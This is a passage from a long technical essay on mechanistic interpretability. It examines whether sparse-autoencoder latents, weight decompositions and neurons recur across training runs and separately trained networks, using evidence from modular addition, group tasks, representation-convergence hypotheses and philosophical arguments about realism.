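They called a latent stable if its rate was at least 0.95, meaning it appeared in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and unstable if its rate was at most 0.05, meaning it appeared in no more than four. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Chance partly determines which latents near the 0.95 cut-off count as stable, because a latent with a true rate of 95% would appear in about 90 runs, give or take two.

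Stable latents matter more than unstable ones. The researchers switched off a random sample of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, then replaced GPT-2's activations with the resulting reconstructions. Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more. Stable latents are active more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%, but this can't explain the result, because four times as many unstable latents are active more often in total.

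Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Descriptions of unstable latents typically concern spelling, such as words starting with "Tor", while those of stable latents more often concern phrases such as "so as to" or broader meanings. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

### When the subspace recurs but the directions don't

A latent can fail to reappear even when a second SAE represents the same information. For example, one run might learn three directions in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a second run might learn three in the same plane at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both dictionaries span that plane, but each direction's best match is 60 degrees away, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent recurs at a cut-off of 0.7.

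We can detect this by comparing subspaces. Let the columns of $X$ be the second run's directions, and let $P$ project vectors onto the subspace found in the first run. Then

$$\frac{\lVert PX\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}$$

is the share of the second run's directions, by squared length, that lies in the first run's subspace. In the example it is 1.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic version of this case with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, but the subspace they spanned recurred far more reliably than chance.

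The same pattern appeared in GPT-2. The main subspace spanned by one run's unstable latents captured another run's unstable latents nearly as well as those of the original run. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents by their directions worked about as well on other runs.

So the repeatable unit may sometimes be a subspace rather than a single direction. This fits the earlier example of numbers with a repeating period, which lie on a circle in a plane. If two SAEs learn different directions in that plane, the difference may not correspond to anything in the network.

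However, the subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over. It is about 500 for the unstable latents, in a layer with 768 dimensions, and about 620 for equally large samples of stable latents. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of any set of directions, so finding such a large subspace again is less impressive than finding a plane again. The subspace also contains about 1,600 latents, and the comparison doesn't show how to divide it into smaller subspaces that might serve as units. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

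### Repeating a decomposition of the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues ran similar checks on VPD, which splits weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents that survive ablation. They compared it with per-layer transcoders, which each approximate one MLP, and cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent can write to several layers. The table gives the average best-match similarity between runs with different seeds.

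| Units | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, output vectors $U$ | 0.48 |
| VPD, input vectors $V$ | 0.52 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained end to end | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |

Transcoders agree much better across seeds when they are trained layer by layer, to reproduce each MLP's output, than when they are trained end to end, to preserve the model's final output, as VPD does. One plausible reason is that layer-by-layer training fixes what each layer must produce, while end-to-end training allows different intermediate activations that lead to the same predictions. If so, the higher agreement partly reflects a narrower task. The transcoders that agree best across seeds aren't necessarily the most faithful to how the model computes.

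The VPD figures look worse when we compare whole subcomponents. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their vectors,

$$\cos(UV^\top, U'V'^\top) = \cos(U,U')\,\cos(V,V'),$$

so two moderate similarities give a low one. Bushnaq and colleagues measured 0.28 for whole subcomponents. That is well above the 0.01 they measured before training, but far too low to call the typical subcomponent the same unit in both runs.

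The number of units VPD finds depends less on how many the analyst allows than it does for transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the capacity of their main decomposition. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. Transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given, whether about 4,000 or 32,000.

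This live count is lower than the figure of about 10,000 for the main decomposition because the two counts use different thresholds. The higher figure includes every subcomponent with a mean causal importance above one in a million. The lower one includes only those that activate at least once per million tokens. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.01 on one token in a thousand has a mean of 0.00001, which passes the first threshold, but it never counts as active if the activation rule ignores values as small as 0.01.

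As a further check for feature splitting, the researchers counted how many units had more than one match in a larger version of the same decomposition, using a cut-off of 0.5. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's output vectors have an average best match of only about 0.48 even between runs of the same size, so many of them may have no match, and the low share doesn't prove that they haven't split. The flat live count is better evidence that they haven't. It suggests that the number of pieces VPD uses is more repeatable than the pieces themselves.

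### From agreement to reality

A method that ignores what the network has learned can easily be repeatable. An analyst who always chose the neurons as units would get the same answer every time. Principal component analysis also returns the same directions when run on the same data, unless two directions have equal variance, but this doesn't make those directions the network's parts.

Two runs of one method share its assumptions and may also share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the company's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains why another team found good matches between SAEs for neighbouring layers. Agreement between methods with different assumptions would be more convincing, but the similarities that Bushnaq and colleagues report are only between runs of the same method.

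Plausible descriptions don't show that the units are natural either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described what activated each latent, and they tested whether the description was good enough to identify the tokens that activated it. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the scores were close to those for trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

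Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve or even amplify. An SAE could then find a latent for a particular word even if the network had learned nothing. In the random models, however, the latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they became less tied to specific tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn anything further from trained models.

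Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of cut-offs, even though many latents still had good descriptions. So stability depends on something that training adds to the network. This is the best reason to treat stability as evidence of real parts, though it doesn't show that each stable latent is one.

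A failure to recur is also hard to interpret. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a synthetic experiment with 3,200 features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, even though the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. The researchers had created the rare features too, so those were just as real. A feature that most runs miss can't recur reliably, so repeatability may favour common features over rare ones.

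Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while forcing every output direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.88 for the quality of their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and worked about as well for editing facts. If directions near a random start are good enough, training may not move them far, which could help explain why different seeds give different dictionaries.

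### A stable core that depends on the recipe

Disagreement between runs doesn't by itself show that a criterion fails the uniqueness test. The training objective might have one best solution that most runs miss, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima in SAE training. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. They also built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often across runs, which after brief training explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. So quite different dictionaries can be about equally good, which suggests that the objective doesn't strongly favour one of them. A large part of the dictionary may still be common to most good solutions.

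Repeatability directly measures whether units are independent of the analyst's choices, but only of the choices that the analyst varies. The stable latents are independent of the seed, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that their number depends on the type of SAE, even on the same layer of GPT-2.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
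| ReLU with a penalty on activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The type of sparse autoencoder that penalises activation is the most stable here and the least accurate. TopK did better in Song and colleagues' synthetic test, so results on synthetic data may not carry over to language models.

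Small changes to training can also have large effects. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the size of an SAE's weights. Across three seeds on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict definition rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most of the latents died. In one pair of SAEs, the live count was 16,384 without the penalty and 1,699 with it. At the rates above, the number of shared latents would have risen only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. An analyst can therefore raise the percentage largely by discarding latents that don't recur.

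Repeatability does best on projectibility. Gerasimov and colleagues defined a latent's stability only by comparing directions, yet it predicted which latents matter for GPT-2's next-word predictions. Jedryszek and Crook found a similar connection. They added a latent's direction to the residual stream and checked whether the model's text moved towards the concept in the latent's description. It did in 13.0% of attempts with the more repeatable SAE, which was trained with a weight penalty, and in 6.3% with the ordinary SAE. However, they could test only latents with a valid description, which were all 300 of those sampled from the ordinary SAE but only 185 of the 300 from the more repeatable one.

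## Universality: whether separately trained networks share units

Two analyses of one network can agree because of a quirk of its training run. Comparing separately trained networks removes that explanation and shows whether the same kind of unit occurs in more than one network.

Researchers use "universality" for at least three claims. Networks may share units, such as neurons that are active on the same inputs. They may share an algorithm and go through the same steps, whichever neurons carry them out. Or they may share only a geometry, so that inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) draw much the same distinctions, and separate all three from the claim that two networks merely give the same outputs.

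### Why a shared geometry isn't enough

Geometry is the easiest of the three to measure. In representational similarity analysis, a researcher runs the same inputs through both networks, tabulates how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs within each network, and correlates the two tables. Rotating one network's activations leaves every distance and angle the same, so it doesn't affect the result.

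Suppose one network with two neurons represents a cat as (1,0), a dog as (0,1) and a picture of both as (1,1). Another network represents them as (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), which is the same arrangement rotated by 45 degrees. A similarity score that rotation doesn't affect will be perfect for these two networks. But the first network has a neuron for each animal, while in the second, one neuron is positive for cats and negative for dogs, and the other is active on all three pictures. We therefore can't use the score to identify which directions are the units in either network.

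CKA has the same limitation, because rotations don't change it either. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, add that CKA can be high for reasons unrelated to shared features, such as outliers or having few examples in a high-dimensional space.

### A few neurons in every hundred

In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues compared separately trained networks to study what they called convergent learning. According to Gurnee and colleagues' summary, the networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues made the bolder claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They had found curve detectors in the early layers of several image classifiers with different architectures, but they admitted that their evidence was anecdotal.

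Gurnee and colleagues tested the claim for individual neurons in language models. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activation correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. Some correlation would appear even if the models shared only a geometry, so they repeated the search after applying a random, approximate rotation to the neurons in each layer of the other model. They then subtracted the second result from the first:

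$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_m \Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with an actual neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a rotated one. If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 before rotation and 0.25 afterwards, its excess is 0.55. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers chose the most favourable conditions they could, so they expect less agreement between models that differ in more than the seed.

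Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. By step 300,000, 5.71% of neurons counted as universal at the cut-off of 0.5, compared with 11.33% at 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6. They report that ablating the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. The second result is surprising, since the others would be about 94% of the neurons, and I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

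If features are in superposition, two models could represent the same feature with different mixtures of neurons, so they may have much in common even when few of their neurons match. Nandan and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues, who trained SAEs on different language models and found significant alignment between their features. Such comparisons need a baseline, because even two SAEs trained on the same network differ in many of their latents. When a latent has no match in another model, the cause may be the SAEs rather than the models.

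Larger structures seem to recur more reliably. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how four small models, trained from different seeds, respond to different patterns of text. It reports that the maps have very similar overall shapes, including a protrusion called the "spacing fin". But this fin developed differently in two of the four models, and the researchers don't know why.

### Adding numbers on a circle

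Small mathematical tasks are a sharper test of universality than language modelling. Researchers can work out the possible algorithms for such a task and check which one a network uses, whereas nobody knows in advance which units a language model should have. The most studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) trained networks to add modulo 59.

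Many such networks place the numbers around a circle. The number $a$ sits at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/59$, where the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out how one transformer uses these circles, and Zhong and colleagues call its algorithm the Clock:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle.
2. Add their angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, because $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$.
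3. Give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

On a twelve-hour dial with 0 at zero degrees, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The second algorithm, the Pizza, works inside the circle and avoids multiplication:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle.
2. Take the point halfway between them.
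3. Double the angle of that point, and score each answer by how well it matches.

The point halfway between 10 and 3 is about (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30° again. The midpoint's angle is always either half the sum of the two angles or 180° away from that, and doubling gives the same result in both cases because it turns the 180° difference into a full circle. A ReLU layer can approximate the doubling, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ and $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

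The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are different. No two numbers are exactly opposite when there are 59 of them, but some are close. The score therefore has an extra factor that shrinks as the two numbers move apart:

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Score for answer $c$ | $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$ | $\lvert\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\rvert\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$ |
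| Correct answer's score depends on $a-b$ | no | yes |
| Accuracy of an example network using only three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. They isolated one circle at a time in a transformer whose attention was fixed at a constant value. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network got only 32.8% of sums right. It did better with three because circles of different frequencies fail on different pairs.

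They then trained many networks with attention set at levels from constant to ordinary. At low levels, the networks mostly used the Pizza algorithm, and at higher levels they used the Clock. The change was sharp, and it came at a higher level in wider networks.

If this is right, two networks can share a task, training data and a circular arrangement of the numbers, and still compute the answer differently. They would have the circle in common as a unit, but not the next stage of the computation. A similarity score for their embeddings could be perfect despite this difference.

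Even the circular embedding doesn't appear in every network trained on modular addition, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of the task. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for deeper ones. Their definition of a circle was strict, but some of the other networks had embeddings that lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

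### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two algorithms are different in practice. They start from earlier evidence that each first-layer neuron, before its ReLU, computes roughly

$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, the whole group depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. Its activity then fills a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. If the shifts are unrelated, the group keeps track of both points separately, and its activity forms a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions.

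They applied principal component analysis to groups of neurons with the same frequency in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, so both had the disc. A third network, which received the two embeddings side by side, needed four dimensions and had the torus. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

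This is good evidence that the two published networks resemble each other at the first layer, but their outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for the other. Also, all the networks share one representation only if we count the disc and the torus as variants of the same thing. That is defensible, because the disc is a projection of the torus, but it is a choice about how finely to classify representations.

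McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, classify more coarsely still. Their model is the Chinese remainder theorem, which says, for instance, that a number below 91 is fixed by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. Only 10 leaves 3 and 10. In a network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a set of candidates that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave one. They prove that $m$ randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

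$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus, $\rho$ is the desired probability of success, and $\delta$ is the required lead of the correct answer as a share of the highest possible score. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, five frequencies are enough for $n = 59$ and eleven for $n = 59{,}000$. In the Clock, Pizza and other networks they trained, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

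So there may be one algorithm at this level of description and two at a finer level, just as two programs can perform the same search with different data structures. These descriptions are nested, so they don't conflict. But at a coarse enough level, any two networks that solve a task share the algorithm "produce the right answer", so a claim of universality is informative only if the shared description rules something out. The description here does, because it predicts how many frequencies a network will use.

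Addition modulo 59 gives a network no reason to prefer one frequency over another, so the frequencies it learns must depend on its random starting weights. If $a + b = c$ modulo 59, then $17a + 17b = 17c$ as well, so multiplying every number by 17 only relabels the addition table, and turns a circle of frequency 1 into a circle of frequency 17. If two networks each learn five of the 29 different frequencies at random, they have none in common 36% of the time. We therefore shouldn't expect separately trained networks to share a particular circle, though they may share the type of unit.

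### Rearranging five objects

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on a wider family of tasks in which the options are not all equivalent. Each task uses a mathematical group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and the network has to name the result of combining two of them. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120.

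Their proposed algorithm uses what mathematicians call a representation, which assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation $a$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each answer $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c = ab$. The simplest useful representation, the sign, is 1 for a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. On its own it only narrows the answer down to 60 candidates. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and separates all 120. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm becomes the Clock.

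In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, 7 neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation and 2 were never active. Ablating the directions for $\rho(ab)$ in the standard representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Across 50 seeds, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often, learned three others less often, and never learned the six-dimensional one. The number of representations they learned also varied. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups and two architectures and found the same algorithm throughout. They call this weak universality, meaning that networks draw on one family of circuits. They found evidence against strong universality, the claim that every network learns the same members of that family.

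But *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) disputes even the weak claim. The team recreated the set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and reports that it "came to different conclusions". According to McCracken and colleagues, the team found circuits based on cosets, which are blocks of related operations such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place.

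Both teams trained the same kind of network on the same task, so they disagree about how to interpret the network. This is a problem for any argument from universality, because a mistaken description that fits the measurements of one network will probably fit many others too.

### Is there one geometry of the world?

For large models, most of the evidence concerns geometry. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Ramidi and Scharp set out the argument behind it. Suppose the world is a series of events, and that photographs, sentences and other data each record every event in a one-to-one code. For two events $a$ and $b$, define

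$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If smoke and fire each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 8%, the ratio is 8, or 3 bits. The code is one-to-one, so this number is the same for images as for text. Some common training methods push the product of two activation vectors towards it. With unlimited data and capacity, an image model and a text model would then arrive at the same geometry, up to a rotation.

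The argument therefore promises nothing about units, even if we grant every assumption, because it leaves the rotation open.

Ramidi and Scharp review the evidence and accept that models share a structure. For example, Schnaus and colleagues matched image categories to words without any paired examples and classified 51.1% of a standard image set correctly, where chance would give 10%. Jha and colleagues translated text embeddings from one model into another's space without paired data and reached cosine similarities of up to 0.92. But Ramidi and Scharp distinguish this claim from four stronger ones, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They reject the last because a shared structure need not match reality. The word "dragon", for instance, has nearly the same neighbours in English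 and Portuguese, though there are no dragons. They think the shared structure comes from patterns in human experience, which shape everything people write, photograph and record.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that systems have similar representations to the extent that they share constraints, such as senses, goals, training data and architecture. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet but not red because of what it needs to find. Bosch and colleagues argue that many of the remaining differences between systems are systematic, whereas the Platonic view treats them as errors that better models would lose. For instance, most image classifiers rely on texture, while people rely more on shape. Nearly all the models in these comparisons also learned from data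 that people made for people. Bosch and colleagues propose training models with much less similar data, objectives and architectures to see where the agreement ends, but they report no such experiment.

I find a shared Umwelt a more plausible explanation of the agreement than the Platonic one, but it doesn't explain units either. Five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seeds have the same data, objective and architecture, and so the same Umwelt, but only a few per cent of their neurons match.

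Similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar mechanisms even within a single model. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They described each answer by its meaning and by which transcoder latents in the question contributed to it. Answers with similar meanings often depended on different latents, so meaning alone was a poor way to group answers by mechanism. They then strengthened or weakened the latents associated with a group. The strength of the intervention correlated with its effect at 0.20 to 0.39 when they grouped answers by both descriptions, and at −0.13 to 0.05 when they grouped them by meaning alone. These mechanisms are estimates that depend on a transcoder and a linear approximation. But if one model can produce similar answers through different mechanisms, two models that give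 similar answers may well use different mechanisms too.

### From convergence to natural kinds

The argument that universal units are natural kinds goes roughly like this:

1. Separately trained networks contain the same units.
2. The best explanation is that the units reflect the structure of the world and not the networks' shared design or the analyst's methods.
3. A grouping that reflects the structure of the world is a natural kind.
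4. So the shared units are natural kinds.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the strongest form of this argument, because it gives a reason to expect convergence whatever the learner is like. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of a system, such as the two halves of a box of gas that has settled down. Wentworth calls a variable $\Lambda$ a natural latent if each part on its own is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and if, given $\Lambda$, neither part tells us anything more about the other. Temperature comes close. (These latents are variables in a model of the world, not entries in an SAE's dictionary.)

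Suppose one learner uses a natural latent $\Lambda$ and another uses a natural latent $M$. Both halves of the box reveal $\Lambda$. If $M$ left any doubt about $\Lambda$, one half would therefore still tell us something about the other, which the definition of $M$ rules out. In symbols,

$$H(\Lambda \mid M) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid M) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about $\Lambda$ and $I$ is the information that one half gives about the other. The same reasoning works with $\Lambda$ and $M$ swapped, so each variable determines the other. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and so does the conclusion.

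This supports premise 2 wherever natural latents exist. How common they are outside examples like the gas is an empirical question. The proof also concerns what a learner knows, not how it is built, so two networks could both know the temperature even if one stores it in a single neuron and the other spreads it over a thousand neurons that also do other things.

Premise 1 holds for curve detectors and induction heads, but not for most neurons in GPT-2 or for the particular frequencies that networks use for modular addition.

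Premise 2 is the weakest, because networks that share units usually have much else in common. For example, all transformers trained with the Adam optimizer may have special coordinates in the residual stream, though these reveal little about how the computation is divided. Shared text can also produce similar units, since SAEs find describable latents even in transformers with random weights. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the data, the architecture and the optimizer one at a time and see which changes make a unit disappear. Most neuron comparisons so far have varied only the random seed.

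Someone who accepts premise 3 might reply to the dragon example that stories about dragons are part of the world, and that a network which groups them together has found a real regularity. That seems right, but the kind it has found is then a kind of text, and it doesn't follow that the network processes such text in one part with clear boundaries.

A unit can also be real without appearing in every network. A circle of frequency 17 may appear in one network and not in the next, but only its frequency depends on the random seed. In a network that has the circle, researchers can isolate it and predict which sums will come out wrong, so it is as real a part as any other.

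### Kinds of network and levels of description

Universality does badly on the uniqueness test. If two networks both have French and German signals, an analyst can combine the signals in each network into the grue-like unit that switches between them at token 500, and these contrived units will match across networks as well as the ordinary ones do. Recurrence counts against such a unit only if the analyst has to find it with a method that doesn't build in the switch. Recurrence also doesn't pick out a level of description, because the pattern of agreement between networks is different for the frequencies, the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and the remainder scheme.

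The results also depend on the cut-offs analysts choose. The share of neurons in GPT-2 small that counted as universal fell steadily as Nandan and colleagues raised their cut-offs, with no sign of a gap between universal neurons and the rest. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled cut-off exists.

Universality does much better on projectibility, and the evidence goes beyond the matching itself. Gurnee and colleagues selected neurons only for their correlation across models, then found that these neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as we would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. Most had a clear interpretation. One was active after a comma, one was active in medical text, and one lowered the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050. Some of what researchers learn about a type of unit also extends to networks they haven't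 examined. After studying a few networks that add modulo 59, an analyst can expect the next one of the same design to combine several frequencies, but has to examine that network to find out which ones.

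## Arguments over whether one decomposition is correct

None of the five criteria reliably identifies a single decomposition of a trained network. A realist about units thinks a correct decomposition exists anyway and better criteria would identify it. A pluralist thinks several decompositions can be equally good, depending on what researchers want to explain. A network may also have many equally faithful decompositions even when researchers agree on what they want to explain.

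### Would success be a miracle?

The main argument for realism comes from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam defended realism about electrons and other unobservable things as "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* applies this reasoning twice, first to a network and then to a researcher's explanation of it:

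1. A trained network makes accurate predictions about data it has never seen.
2. This would be a miracle if its internal variables did not correspond, at least roughly, to real features of the data. The network therefore contains a real explanation of its own behaviour, which the paper calls the "ur-explanation".
3. A researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations in every layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent.
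4. This would be another miracle if the researcher's explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.
5. So the explanation is roughly correct, and the units it mentions are real.

The third step needs a test for what activations represent, and the paper takes one from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a direction to represent French, for example, it must carry information about whether the text is French, and removing that information must make the model worse at its task. Adding the direction to a German sentence must also mislead the model into treating the sentence as French.

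The paper also concludes that the ur-explanation is unique, but its steps show at most that a successful explanation is roughly true. Two explanations that divide the network differently could both pass the test in step 3. The paper's own example of an unhelpful explanation, a complete record of every multiplication and addition that the network performs on an input, predicts all the activations perfectly. Rotating the residual stream gives another perfect record with different coordinates, so even perfect prediction doesn't favour either set of coordinates.

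Successful control is even weaker evidence, because an addition that was never part of the original model can also achieve it. In the emoticon experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues compared their hand edit of one subcomponent with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They measured how strongly each change made the model predict "o" and how much it disturbed other predictions. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and across the whole dataset. With only ten examples, it did better near the emoticons but not across the dataset.

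A realist can answer that LoRA was trained to produce this result, whereas the hand edit was based on understanding what the subcomponent did. The distinction is fair because the no-miracles argument concerns predictions that weren't fitted to the outcome. But the researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so one success doesn't show how often such predictions work.

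The argument also depends on how many false explanations would pass the tests. Suppose one candidate explanation in a thousand is true, true ones always pass, and false ones pass 5% of the time. For every true explanation that passes, about 50 false ones pass too, so an explanation that passes has only a 2% chance of being true. In most sciences, nobody can list all the candidates to check, but researchers can list a great many of them for a very small neural network.

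### Counting the rivals

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests two common ways of explaining a neural network, using networks that compute simple logical functions. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The first starts with a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections. A circuit counts as perfect if it still computes XOR after everything else is deleted. The researchers then looked for ways to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates' values always matched the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

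The second starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that could implement it. The researchers tried two algorithms and accepted a location only if every interchange intervention had the predicted effect. They found acceptable locations for both algorithms, 159 in total.

A smaller example shows that one network can have several interpretations. Let the inputs be $a$ and $b$, and let an output above 1.5 mean "true".

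| Inputs | $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b)$ | $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ | Output: $1+h_1-3h_2-h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| one is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron $h_2$ is an AND gate, and $h_3$ is true when neither input is. But $h_1$ takes three values. If we count both 1 and 2 as "true", it is an OR gate, and if we count only 2, it is an AND gate. Either way, the three gates together determine the right answer. Deleting $h_3$ leaves a smaller perfect circuit, because the outputs become 1, 2 and 0, which are still on the correct sides of 1.5. In that circuit, $h_1$ can only be read as an OR gate.

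Choosing the smallest circuit therefore leaves one explanation in this case, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

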